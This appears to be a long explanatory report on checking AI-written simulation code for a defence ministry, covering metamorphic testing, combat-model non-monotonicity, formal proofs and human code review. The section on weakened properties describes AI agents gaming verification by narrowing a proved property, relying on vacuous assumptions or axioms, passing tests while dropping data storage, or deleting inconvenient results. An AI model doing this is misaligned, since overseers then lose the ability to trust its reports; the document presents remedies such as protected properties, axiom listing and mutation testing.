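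No history check could have found this, because the duration had never varied. The researchers built a tool called Vouch that decides separately for each what-if question whether to release the program's answer. It begins with a language model, which turns the question into a structured description of the change, such as "one technician is unavailable from 8:00 to 12:00 in run 11". Vouch releases the answer only if all of these conditions hold:

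1. The description is valid. The run and the technicians exist in the records, and the times and values are possible.
2. The program exactly reproduces the recorded history of that run.
3. The program has no earlier failure on file for the same kind of change to the same target.
4. No test chosen for this question fails.
5. At least one test that exercises the changed input runs and passes.

The tests are metamorphic relations aimed at the requested change. For the loan question, Vouch adds an hour to a different applicant's form. That applicant's results must change, and nothing may change before the program first uses the new duration. The faulty loan program fails because its results stay the same. Other kinds of change have their own rules. For example, an unavailable technician may not start any task during the absence.

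Other tests change something that should not affect the result, such as the length of a step that an applicant never reached. These cannot satisfy the fifth condition, because a program that ignored every input would pass them. For questions about factories and computer clusters, a test must pass both on the requested change and on a similar change elsewhere.

### What the tests caught and what they cost

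The researchers tested 86 programs, which five AI models had built on three platforms, with 547 questions about loan applications, a pharmacy, factories and computer clusters. Of these questions, 91 concerned rules that had changed or been reworded since the models wrote the programs. The researchers took the right answers from separate reference simulators, which they checked against second implementations.

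Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 built 62 of the programs. Without the 91 questions about altered rules, this gave 7,056 program-question pairs.

| Checks applied | Pairs answered | Wrong answers released |
|---|---|---|
| Only the platform's own acceptance check | 90.0% | 277 |
| History check | 85.1% | 207 |
| History check and randomly chosen tests | 84.9% | 205 |
| Vouch | 80.1% | 5 |

Adding randomly chosen tests to the history check removed only two more wrong answers, while adding tests chosen to match the question removed about 200, so the benefit came mainly from how the tests were chosen.

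Of the 277 errors, 195 came from questions that changed how often cases take each route through a process. One loan question asked when a case would end if 30 per cent of cases went one way at a decision point and 70 per cent the other. Six programs answered 47,253 seconds, the recorded value, but the right answer was 207,014. Vouch found another case that had to switch routes under the new percentages, detected that it had not switched, and withheld the answer.

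Vouch also withheld 430 of the 6,075 correct answers, or about 7 per cent. Its checks added little computing time, about one and a half extra program runs per question.

The benefit also depended heavily on who or what had built the program. Of the 207 wrong answers that survived the history check, 202 came from a single platform. The 16 programs from an ordinary coding agent gave no wrong answers, so checking them brought no gain. Programs built by weaker open models failed the history check so often that Vouch released answers to only 4.2 per cent of the questions put to them.

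The method would need a lot of work before a ministry could use it. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues wrote the tests by hand, one for each kind of change, and the software that reads the records relies on a fixed document layout. A program could reproduce the loan and pharmacy records exactly because they were artificial and listed every random draw, whereas records of real engagements contain no such list.

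Vouch released no answers when the researchers changed the rules by adding one worker to a team. Every program failed the history check, presumably because the old team size was built into the code. Without Vouch, 47.1 per cent of the programs' answers to these questions were wrong, so caution was justified, but Vouch withheld the correct answers too. This is a serious drawback for defence, where ministries often use simulations to study forces or tactics for which they have no records. When the researchers only reworded the rules, Vouch still released 72.1 per cent of the answers, all of them correct.

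### Past engagements with one shot per missile

The faulty air-base simulator could pass a history check in the same way as the loan program. Suppose the ministry has records of past attacks on the base, when interceptors were so scarce that the defenders never fired more than one at a missile. About 30 per cent of the missiles got through. The simulator reproduces this figure because its single draw per missile is correct when there is only one shot. The number of shots never varied in the records, just as the time spent on the form never varied for the loan applicants. More records of the same kind would not reveal the fault, however accurate they were.

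The ministry is asking about adding batteries, which would expose more missiles to a second or third interceptor, so the test has to vary the number of shots per missile. Going from one shot to two should cut the leakers from 12.0 to 3.6, but the faulty program still gives 12.0. Under a rule like Vouch's, the ministry would then reject the program's answer about six batteries, even though the program had passed the history check.

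The size of the change matters as well as its direction. Suppose a different fault made every second shot hit with probability 0.35 instead of 0.7. The leakers would fall from 12.0 to 40 × 0.3 × 0.65 = 7.8. This program would pass a test that required only some decrease, but fail one that required 3.6 leakers.

Random variation complicates such comparisons, because two runs usually differ even if the input under test has no effect. Testers can repeat each run many times and compare the averages, a method called statistical metamorphic testing. *Testing Causality in Scientific Modelling Software* (2022), which covers programs such as the epidemic simulator Covasim, identifies the amount of computation this requires as a major limitation for scientific models.

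Matching the random draws takes much less work. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues tied every draw in their loan and pharmacy simulations to a case and step, so that changing one case did not affect the draws for the others. The ministry could tie each draw to a missile and a shot. The first shot at missile 7 would then have the same result in both runs, and the only difference between the runs would come from the second shots.

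With matched draws, a single pair of runs is nearly conclusive. In the faulty code, the second shots never make a difference, so the same missiles get through in both runs. In correct code, the probability that the first shot misses a given missile and the second hits it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The probability that the second shots make no difference to any of the 40 missiles is therefore 0.79⁴⁰, or about one in 12,000.

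### When reinforcements make a side lose

The relation that more force never hurts is unsafe for testing a whole combat simulator, because a correct program can break it. Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa (1991), in *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models*, a report for the research organisation RAND, showed that adding forces to one side of a simple simulated battle can make that side do worse. They call this behaviour non-monotonic, meaning that the outcome doesn't move steadily in one direction as the force grows.

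The finding matters most for studies that compare options, such as the ministry's comparison of four batteries with six. A later journal version, *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (1997), notes that few combat modellers claim to predict the result of a battle, but many say that their models can show which of two forces is better. Using a model this way requires that adding to a force never makes the outcome worse for that force.

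The RAND model has no randomness and only a few rules, which Vinyard (2001) lists in *Reducing non-monotonicities in combat models*. In the model, a small, effective Blue force fights a larger, less effective Red one.

| Rule | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Losses in each time step | 1 for every 2,048 Red troops | 1 for every 512 Blue troops |
| Calls for reserves | When Red has at least 4 times as many troops, or Blue falls below 80% of its starting strength | When Red has at most 2.5 times as many troops, or Red falls below 80% of its starting strength |
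| Withdraws | When Red has at least 10 times as many troops, or Blue falls below 70% | When Red has at most 1.5 times as many troops, or Red falls below 70% |
| Reserves | Up to 5 blocks of 300, each arriving 70 steps after the call | The same |

The trouble comes from the decisions to call reserves and to withdraw, which depend on how the battle is going. Suppose 2,000 Red troops attack 500 Blue troops. The ratio is exactly 4, the threshold for calling reserves, so Blue calls them at once. If Blue starts with 510 troops, the ratio is 3.92 and, at these loss rates, takes about 14 steps to reach 4. Blue's first 300 reserves therefore arrive about 14 steps later, and during that delay Blue has almost 300 fewer troops in the fight than if it had started with 500.

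The arrival of reserves changes the ratio, which changes when Red calls for its own reserves and when either side withdraws. The delay may not lose the battle by itself, but small differences in timing can build up until the other side wins. Vinyard found that even the computer's rounding of numbers could affect the outcome after 3,278 steps.

The relation holds for some ranges of inputs and fails for others. With 900 Blue troops, Red wins only if it starts with about 2,800 troops or more. With 450 Blue troops, the winner switches back and forth many times as Red's starting strength rises from 700 to 1,800. Vinyard also varied other inputs, such as the size and delay of the reserves, and found non-monotonic behaviour in 78 of the 144 sets of battles he examined.

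Dewar and colleagues showed that larger models can also produce non-monotonic results, such as a side doing worse when it is given more force. Vinyard describes a case in the US Army's Vector-in-Command model, where analysts investigated non-monotonic results and concluded that the code and the data were both correct. A tester who had treated "more force never hurts" as a rule would have reported a fault that did not exist.

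An extra rule could produce the same effect at the air base. Suppose the base calls in fighters if it has fewer than five batteries, and the fighters destroy ten missiles before the batteries fire. With four batteries, 64 interceptors then face 30 missiles. Four missiles face three shots and 26 face two, so the expected number of leakers is 4 × 0.027 + 26 × 0.09 = 2.45. With five batteries, no fighters come and 80 interceptors face all 40 missiles, so the expected number is 3.6. Adding the fifth battery makes the result worse, even though the code follows the specification.

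### Relations that survive

Vinyard writes that Dewar and colleagues knew of only two sure ways to deal with the problem. Analysts can remove the modelled decisions or confirm that the model behaves monotonically in the region they care about, and testers can use both methods.

The tester can remove the decisions by fixing them in advance, so that they are the same in both runs. In the example with fighters, the tester would compare four and five batteries with the fighters always present, and then with the fighters always absent. An extra battery should reduce the leakers both times. The ministry's original specification already fixes the decisions, because the defenders allot their interceptors before the attack. With an even allotment, each additional interceptor multiplies one missile's chance of getting through by 0.3 and leaves the other missiles' chances unchanged. The relation between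 one shot and two, which exposes the misplaced draw, is therefore safe to use.

Other relations hold whatever the simulated commanders decide. One is the earlier rule that destroyed missiles and leakers add up to the number that attacked. Another, which Vouch applies, is that two runs with the same random draws must be identical until the changed input first has an effect. Swapping the Red and Blue labels, along with every number and rule attached to them, must also swap the results. Testers can check these relations on the full simulator with few false alarms, although the faulty air-base program would pass all of them.

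Another option is to change the model. Vinyard reports that one analyst, Cooper, eliminated the reversals in the battles he studied by making each side count its reserves before deciding to withdraw. Adding randomness can also smooth the results. When Vinyard made the loss rates random, his measure of non-monotonic behaviour fell on average by a factor of about 10,000. But some other combinations of random inputs made it about 100 times worse. Lucas (1997) also found, in *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models*, that where randomness is added, and how much, can have substantial consequences. A checker should not make such changes to get a test to pass. They belong in the specification, where someone has to justify them as realistic.

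The ministry cares about only a small range of cases, so it can run the full simulator with four, five and six batteries against forty missiles, and repeat this with slightly different hit probabilities and arrival times. If adding a battery increases the number of leakers, someone should trace the increase to the rule that caused it. If that rule is in the specification, as the one for calling fighters is, the air-defence specialist can say whether a real commander would behave that way. A rule that is not in the specification is a fault in the code.

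## Formal verification: what can be proved and what cannot

Tests check the air-base simulator only on the inputs that testers choose, whereas a formal proof covers every possible input. Someone states a property that the code must have, a person or an AI writes a mathematical proof that the code has it, and a separate program, the proof checker, confirms every step. The ministry can then rely on that property without reading the code or trusting the AI that wrote it.

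### Proving that every shot gets a fresh draw

The specification gives each shot its own independent draw. To state this as a property, number the shots in an attack 0, 1, 2 and so on, in the order in which the program decides them. Let r[0], r[1], r[2] and so on be the numbers that the random-number generator produces. Shot 0 should use r[0], shot 1 should use r[1], and so on:

```
for every attack that the specification allows,
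for every sequence r of numbers between 0 and 1,
for every missile m in the attack:
    m.destroyed == (r[k] < 0.7 for at least one shot k at m)
```

The last line means that the program marks a missile as destroyed exactly when the random number for at least one of the shots at it was below 0.7. The property assumes that shots have their own sequence of random numbers, as each source of randomness does in Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira's factory simulator. If the radar code shared that sequence, it could use up some of the numbers between shots.

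The proof for correct code relies on a loop invariant, a statement that is true before a loop starts and after each pass. Here the invariant is that after *k* shots the program has taken exactly *k* random numbers and marked the right missiles for those shots.

1. Before the first shot, the program has taken no numbers and marked no missiles, so the invariant is true.
2. Suppose it is true after *k* shots. For the next shot the program takes r[k], and marks the target if r[k] is below 0.7. It has now taken *k* + 1 numbers, and the marks are right for *k* + 1 shots.
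3. The invariant therefore holds after the last shot, when it amounts to the property itself.

Step 2 fails for the faulty code as soon as a missile faces a second shot, because the program doesn't draw a new random number for that shot. Many verification tools would also print a counterexample, such as one missile, two shots, and the random numbers 0.9 and 0.5. The second shot should destroy the missile, but the faulty code compares 0.9 with 0.7 twice and lets the missile through. Step 2 would also fail for a program that reset its generator before every shot, because it would use r[0] each time.

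The specification's 0.3ⁿ then follows if the random numbers are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. The proof does not show that the generator's numbers are close enough to independent, so this has to be assumed.

### What the ministry still has to trust

The proof may be very long, and an AI may have written it badly, but an invalid proof does no harm if the checker rejects it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proofs one of the best uses of language models because the checker rejects any nonsense and the AI has to try again. The checker is a small program, so specialists can examine it thoroughly. Mathematicians also used such checkers for demanding proofs long before AI wrote any. In 2005, *Rocq*, the checker used in the Anthropic project below, checked a roughly 60,000-line proof of the four-colour theorem, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked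 Proofs* (2026).

A checker compares the proof with a mathematical description of the code, and that description may be wrong or incomplete. Category, a blockchain company, proved that any transaction its system accepts will be able to pay its fees. The proof was about a model of the system, so a programmer could still introduce an error when writing the real code. Likewise, the Python for the air base could still have the draw in the wrong place even if the property had been proved for a mathematical version of the loop.

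Proofs can also contain axioms, which are statements the checker accepts without proof. The Ethereum Foundation catalogued the assumptions behind a set of proofs for SP1, a virtual machine. These assumptions included that certain lookup tables are correct and that memory is consistent. Such assumptions may be reasonable, but anyone relying on the proofs needs to see the list.

### Proofs that code is safe and proofs that it is right

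Some properties are desirable in almost any program, such as never reading or writing outside its own memory and never letting a number overflow the space reserved for it. Stating these properties doesn't require knowing what a program is for, which makes them relatively easy to prove for many programs at once.

The faulty air-base code would pass a proof of this kind. Python already prevents most memory errors, so the nearest equivalent is a proof that the program never stops with an unexpected error, and nothing in the faulty loop can cause one. If the ministry rewrote the loop in C, where memory errors are common, a proof of memory safety would succeed and the program would still report 12.0 leakers.

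A proof of function shows that the output obeys the specification. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, gives the example of lean-zip, a data-compression program proved to return the original after compressing and then decompressing any data. This is much stronger than proving that the program won't crash, but a program that left the data unchanged would also have this property, without compressing anything. Similarly, the property for the air base doesn't cover how many shots each missile gets, so the ministry would need a separate proof that the program allots the interceptors evenly.

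### 123 libraries in a few weeks

Until recently, proofs were too expensive for most software. The usual example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. At that rate, the 3,000 lines of adjudication code in the air-base simulator would take about seven person-years.

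Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a much faster project, carried out with Theorem, a verification firm. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs and watch for crashes. It turned these tests into statements about every input up to a set size. Claude then proved the statements, and the core of Rocq checked the proofs. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

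OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs came to about 180 million lines. That is too much for anyone to read, but a trustworthy checker makes reading it unnecessary. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including one in the libexpat library that let certain inputs overflow a buffer.

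The guarantee has definite limits, which the table draws from EconoTimes and OpenNET.

| What the proofs cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|
| 239 test programs that call the libraries | Other ways of calling the libraries |
| Inputs under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Programs with a single thread and all their libraries built in | Several threads, and libraries loaded while the program runs |
| Code compiled for RISC-V processors, with a model of Linux and a fixed amount of memory | Other processors, and faults in real hardware |
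| No crash, memory error or failed assertion | Whether the output is correct |

RISC-V is a fairly simple processor design, and most desktop computers and servers use the more complicated x86. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the two companies believe is the first published proof to cover the whole run of an ordinary Linux program on x86. Like Anthropic, they verify the compiled program, so a bug in the compiler cannot invalidate the result.

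The comparison with seL4 makes AI look better than it should, because seL4's proof shows that the code does what its specification says, while the 239 proofs rule out only crashes and similar failures. The Anthropic project also produced proofs that code meets a specification. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, follows the published standard. The project also generated an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal description of Python's behaviour.

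Because that description could itself have been wrong, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed for 99.95 per cent of them, and the remaining 850 or so involved known edge cases. A ministry could check a formal specification in the same way wherever it has something to compare it with, such as the hand calculations for the simplified air base.

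### How often AI succeeds

Researchers mostly measure AI's ability to write verified code in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus verifies programs written in Rust. Both use an automatic solver for most of the logical work, but the programmer often still has to supply hints such as loop invariants. The Dafny paper *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) notes that most developers have never learned the logic behind these hints. The Dafny researchers built a tool in which a language model writes them. In Lean, a proof assistant like Rocq, the author usually has to spell out more of the argument.

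Claude does well on short Lean exercises. According to ScienceToStartup's summary of a 2026 evaluation, it wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8 per cent of the problems in the CLEVER benchmark. The benchmark's own scoring, which tests for equivalence with a reference specification, accepted 81.3 per cent. Overly strict scoring may explain some of the difference, but the gap also suggests how hard it can be to establish that two formal statements mean the same thing. The ministry would face that difficulty without a reference specification to compare with.

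Success on exercises is weaker evidence about a whole simulator than success on a project such as the Python interpreter, which the researchers verified with Verus. A failed attempt can also be useful. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny of Anthropic used a couple of short prompts to have Claude Opus 5.5 write formal models of a software toolkit, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but not a way to determine whether the code is correct.

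Formal specifications are little used in defence software. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) says their use in software generally is limited because they are difficult to write, and advises using "automatically verified evidence, when possible, not manually vetted documents". AI may help write the specifications. In *Supporting Formal Software Verification with Large Language Models*, Wang, Farrell and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to turn plain-English requirements into properties that a verifier could check. They tried it on nine systems from the defence contractor Lockheed Martin that combine software with physical equipment.

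### A formal notation for simulations

Python code is a poor starting point for proofs about a simulator because it mixes the rules of the model with details of the program. The Discrete Event System Specification (DEVS) separates the two. It is a mathematical notation for models in which events, such as a missile arriving or a battery finishing an engagement, happen at particular moments. The table shows the parts of a DEVS model for a hypothetical battery that deals with one missile at a time.

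| Part of a DEVS model | The battery |
|---|---|
| States | Idle or busy, with a queue of waiting missiles |
| Time advance: how long a state lasts if nothing interrupts it | Idle lasts indefinitely, busy lasts 10 seconds |
| External transition: what an incoming event changes | A new missile makes an idle battery busy, or joins the queue of a busy one |
| Internal transition: what happens when the time runs out | The battery takes the next missile, or becomes idle if the queue is empty |
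| Confluent transition: what happens if both occur at the same moment | The battery finishes its engagement before it accepts the new missile |
| Output | The result of the engagement |

The confluent transition is easy to forget in ordinary code, where the order of two simultaneous events may depend on which line the programmer wrote first. Parallel DEVS, the version in the table, requires the modeller to define this transition.

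Vasa, Sarjoughian and Yellig (2026), in *LLM-based Framework for Generating and Verifying Parallel DEVS Statecharts*, check models of this kind while an AI is writing them. A statechart is a diagram of the states and the transitions between them. The method has five main steps:

1. From a description of the system, a language model writes facts in English, such as "if a job arrives while the processor is idle, the processor becomes busy".
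2. A language model separately writes a list of conditions that the finished model should meet.
3. A language model translates the facts and the conditions into propositional logic, which joins true-or-false statements with words such as "and", "not" and "implies".
4. A conventional solver checks that neither list contradicts itself, and then that each condition follows from the facts. To do this, it adds the opposite of the condition to the facts. If no combination of true and false satisfies them all, the condition must follow.
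5. The language model revises the facts if any conditions fail, and eventually writes the statechart from them.

The researchers tested whether this helped by rebuilding the statecharts by hand in UPPAAL, a model checker that explores every state a model can reach. They looked for deadlocks, in which nothing further can happen, and for states the model could never enter. They found substantial improvement.

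The logic check has three weaknesses. Language models write both the facts and the conditions, so the same misreading can appear in both and pass the check. If some conditions still fail after the permitted number of revisions, the method uses the facts that meet the most conditions. The solver also checks only the facts, not the statechart that the AI writes from them.

Propositional logic has no notion of time. The published example translates the rule that a busy processor with an empty queue becomes idle as "busy and not queue implies idle". Taken literally, this formula requires a busy processor with an empty queue to be idle at the same time. The solver finds no contradiction because none of the formulas rules out a processor being both busy and idle.

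None of these checks would find the fault in the air-base code. A description of the battery could include the statement "each shot has its own draw", but propositional logic would treat it as a single true-or-false symbol with no connection to the loop. The search for deadlocks would find nothing, because the faulty program never gets stuck and every missile can still either be destroyed or get through the defence.

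### Checking every state

Model checking is more useful when someone supplies a property about results. Take one missile and two shots, and treat each draw as simply a hit or a miss. There are four cases, and the faulty code is wrong in one of them:

| First draw | Second draw | Correct result | Faulty code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Hit | Destroyed | Destroyed |
| Hit | Miss | Destroyed | Destroyed |
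| Miss | Hit | Destroyed | Gets through |
| Miss | Miss | Gets through | Gets through |

A model checker would try all four and report the third. Model checking has also helped with AI-written code for programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run factory machinery. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira cite a study in which adding a syntax checker, a compiler and a model checker raised the success rate from 47 to 72 per cent. The figures do not show how much of the gain came from the model checker. Controllers suit model checking because they have relatively few states and their designers can often specify what must never happen, such as two valves being open together.

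### Why simulators are harder

A combat simulator has far more states. Forty missiles, each either flying or destroyed, have 2⁴⁰ possible combinations, or about 1.1 trillion, before counting positions, speeds or remaining interceptors. A model checker cannot simply try them all. A proof by loop invariant doesn't have to, because the same argument covers four missiles or forty, but a person or an AI has to find the invariant. Checking a small case, as in the table above, takes less work but misses any fault that appears only with more missiles.

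Rounding is another obstacle to proof. Programs usually store numbers in floating point, a format that keeps about 16 digits and rounds off the rest. In Python, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. A proof that treats numbers as exact may therefore not hold for the program. Rounding hardly matters when the program compares a random draw with 0.7, but it could change whether a missile counts as within 20 km of a radar, and in the RAND combat model it could change the outcome of a battle.

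Proof assistants can handle rounding, though the work is laborious. *Autoformalizing Double Rounding* (2026), from the University of Washington research group UW PLSE, describes using Claude to put a paper on one narrow rounding problem into the proof assistant Lean. The problem arises when a computer rounds a number twice. For example, 0.349 rounds to 0.3, but rounding it first to 0.35 and then to one decimal place gives 0.4. The researcher needed a costly subscription to get through the work.

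Randomness limits what a property can express. Many formal tools describe a single run as a sequence of states. *What TLA+ can and can't check* (Wayne, 2026) explains how one of them, TLA+, states that something is always true, true in the next state, or eventually true. "The average number of leakers is 6.96" instead concerns all possible runs, weighted by their probabilities. A correct program can produce 12 leakers in one run, so no rule about a single run's total would exclude the faulty program. The property for the air base avoids this problem by describing how each run must use its random numbers and leaving the averaging to a short calculation.

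That calculation is no longer possible once terrain, decoys and reloading are switched on. The ministry could still prove that each shot gets a fresh random draw, that the numbers of shots fired at any two missiles differ by at most one, and that the missiles destroyed and the missiles that get through add up to the number launched. It could not prove that the full simulator's average is right, because nobody has a definition of the right average apart from the simulator itself.

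Wayne's central point is that people can't verify code without a property to check it against. Most of what a combat simulator does has no agreed formal statement. For instance, nobody may have written down how quickly a battery should switch to a new target when its radar fails, in which case no proof can show that the code gets this wrong. The obvious rule that more force never worsens a side's outcome is false for many correct models.

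Most verification tools do not accept ordinary Python, so the ministry would probably have the AI rewrite the 150 adjudication functions in a language such as Dafny, which can produce Python from verified code. The other 57,000 lines could stay as they are, with tests for the points where they connect to the rewritten functions.

### When the AI weakens the property

An AI agent with instructions to produce a proof may find it easier to change the property than to repair the code. Suppose it alters one line:

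```
for every attack in which each missile faces exactly one shot,
for every sequence r of numbers between 0 and 1,
for every missile m in the attack:
    m.destroyed == (r[k] < 0.7 for at least one shot k at m)
```

The faulty code has this property, because one draw per missile is correct when there is one shot per missile. The checker would accept the proof, which is valid, and a summary saying "fresh draws: proved" would look just like the summary for the real property. An assumption that never holds is worse, because any statement can be proved from it. For example, the air-base program stops with an error if a scenario has more than six batteries, so no attack with seven batteries ever completes, and any statement about the results of a completed one is true. The agent could also add the property as an axiom, which needs no proof.

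This is the same problem as when an agent rewrites a test to pass it, and the remedies are similar. The ministry should keep the properties where the agent cannot edit them. Axiom, a company that uses AI agents to write Lean proofs, has a separate tool confirm that the theorem in the finished proof is the one its staff set. The ministry should also have the checker list every axiom, and confirm that the assumptions allow the cases that matter, beginning with the four-battery and six-battery attacks.

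Mutation testing can also check properties. If someone deliberately changes the code so that shots share a random draw, and the proof still passes, the property is too weak to catch that error. The weakened property above would fail this test.

Supporters of formal verification reply that people then need to read only the properties. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* takes this furthest. The company had AI translate material from Rocq into Lean and wrote a single general requirement for a correct translation, so the human work stayed the same however much the AI translated. The company reports that this was 350 times faster than verifying by hand. A ministry could use the same idea to have an AI move an old, accredited simulator into a modern language, because "gives the same results as the old program" is one requirement. The air-base simulator is new and has no old program to match, so people have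 to write each of its requirements.

The reply is right that four lines about draws are much easier to check than the code, or than a proof that may be many times longer. But readers also have to check every definition those lines use. If the AI defined "shot k at m" to include only the first shot at each missile, the four lines would look the same but would cover only those first shots.

Even specialists can get short specifications wrong. Symbolic Software (2026) reported three bugs in libcrux, a library of formally verified encryption code, and traced one to a wrong specification of a decompression step. Symbolic Software is in a bitter dispute with Cryspen, the library's developer, but this kind of error is plausible because a valid proof can show that code matches a wrong formula.

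A property missing from a specification is harder to notice than one that is wrong. Lorica describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and still passed every test. A reader could have approved each written requirement without noticing that the most obvious one, storing the data, was missing. Vaughan (2026) describes a more cautious arrangement for security software in SPARK, a language designed for verification. The agent's code must pass the prover, then tests with known answers, then a check that it works with other software. A person then reviews the specification. Vaughan quotes the principle that what an agent can establish is "bounded by the strength of its feedback".

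For the air base, the air-defence specialist who approved the written specification should also approve the formal properties, with help from someone who can read the notation. They can work through small cases together. For example, the specialist could be given one missile, two shots and the numbers 0.9 and 0.5, and would only have to say whether the missile should survive.

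## Human review: what people should read when they cannot read everything

Proofs and tests cover only the properties someone thought to write down. A person who reads the code can also notice a problem nobody listed, such as a situation missing from the specification. But at 300 lines an hour, one person would need 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work, to read the air-base simulator's 60,000 lines.

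The ministry could afford to have someone read everything once, because five weeks of one salary is small next to the price of two missile batteries. Keeping up with changes would be harder. If the AI rewrote a tenth of the program every week, someone would have to spend 20 hours a week reading the new code. Even a person who read all 60,000 lines could miss the misplaced draw.

### How fast people can read, and how much they miss

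Most of the evidence on reading speed and missed faults comes from human-written code. Boehm and Basili (2001), in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, report that peer reviews catch between 31 and 93 per cent of defects, with a median of about 60 per cent. They add that the share depends on the program's size and complexity, and on how many of its defects are easier to catch by running it, such as algorithm defects. The misplaced draw is an algorithm defect, so reviewers may have less than a 60 per cent chance of catching it.

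Industry guidelines often recommend reading about 200 lines an hour, and reviewers who read more than about 450 usually find fewer defects per line than average. A pace of 300 lines an hour is therefore reasonable but not especially careful. At 200 lines an hour, reading the whole simulator would take 300 hours.

AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports that the number of defects found per line fell sharply once a review covered more than 200 lines, and recommends reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at once. The fall may be partly because large changes contain more routine code with fewer faults, but reviewers probably also lose concentration.

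The same article estimates at least 50 defects per 1,000 lines of new code, but says the figure varies with the language and the type of project. At that rate, the 3,000 lines of adjudication code would contain at least 150 defects, most of them presumably trivial. AI-written code may have fewer, but if a reviewer reads all 3,000 lines and reports no defects, the ministry should ask how closely they read.

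NASA's *Peer Review and Inspections Including Checklists* limits inspection meetings to two hours and tells organisers to choose material that covers the critical areas and fits the time available. Under NASA's procedure, the code's author also points out the most important parts and answers questions. When an AI wrote the code, there may be nobody who can do this. The reviewers could ask the AI, but it might give a convincing but wrong reason for drawing one number per missile.

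According to Boehm and Basili, reviewers who read from assigned perspectives, each with its own procedure, catch about 35 per cent more defects than undirected reviewers. For the air base, the ministry could direct reviewers by turning each rule in the specification into a question. The rule about independent draws would become "If a missile faces two shots, how many times does the program execute this line?" A reader who must answer that for every random draw is much more likely to find the fault than one who is asked whether the code looks right.

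### How people review AI-written code now

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can review before the project merges it into the main code. AI has greatly increased the amount of code programmers submit. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that regular contributors to the open-source AI projects it studied submitted a median of 183 per cent more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first quarter of 2024.

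As the amount of code grew, human comments per 1,000 lines fell to 36 per cent of the early 2024 rate for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46 per cent for other changes. But a person other than the author formally reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes without signs of AI use, as before. People probably gave each line less attention because they had so much more code to cover, although the drop in comments could also mean that the code had improved or that automatic reviewers had already raised the obvious points.

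*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes) on the code-sharing site GitHub. About 61 per cent had no recorded review, and only 16 per cent had a recorded review in which a person took part.

Much of this seems to reflect the projects involved. In projects with both kinds of pull request, people took part in reviewing 30 per cent of the AI-written ones and 31 per cent of the human-written ones. Their comments differed more. About a quarter of those on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, compared with less than 2 per cent on human-written changes. The records may also understate how much people read, since someone can read a change without commenting.

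When people do review AI-written code, they may have more to discuss. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that reviewers exchanged 11.8 per cent more rounds of comments on it than on human-written code. The result is based on 278,790 review conversations, according to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026).

Faults that reviewers miss are harder to count, because nobody has a full list. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 review tasks from open-source projects, each with a known bug. People had found half of these bugs before the projects merged the code and half afterwards. The paper's figure of 50 per cent for bugs caught by human reviewers alone therefore follows from how the researchers built the collection. The true share is lower if the projects still contain bugs that nobody has found.

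The comparison between kinds of bug is more useful. People were better than AI reviewers at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, but worse at noticing severe bugs. The misplaced draw is a severe bug in tidy code, so people may be more likely than AI reviewers to miss it.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents and found that 69 per cent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code. 51 per cent found it difficult to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Even so, 52 per cent said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. The survey did not measure how long developers spent reviewing, but Wu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which programmers using the AI assistant Copilot spent about a fifth of their time verifying its suggestions.

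The survey also covered the actions that agents ask permission to take, such as running a command or reading a file. Among the careful code reviewers, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67 per cent of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. For six of the seven types of action, developers of safety-critical systems reported approving without looking closely more often than others did. Reviewing the finished code would not reveal, for example, that an agent had deleted the results of an inconvenient run. These percentages are rough because the respondents were volunteers describing their own habits.

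### What a 70 per cent rejection rate shows

Leroy Mrozowski leads software modernisation at the Dahlgren Division of the US Naval Surface Warfare Center, where developers use an AI model hosted inside the division's own network. He said teams there reject about 70 per cent of AI-generated code before it reaches production, according to GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*.

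This is good evidence that Dahlgren's developers do not simply accept what the AI gives them, but it reveals little about the code they keep. Mrozowski's remark leaves unclear whether the 70 per cent refers to lines, suggestions or whole changes, and why the developers rejected them. They might reject code because it is wrong, or only because it is clumsy or duplicates something they already have.

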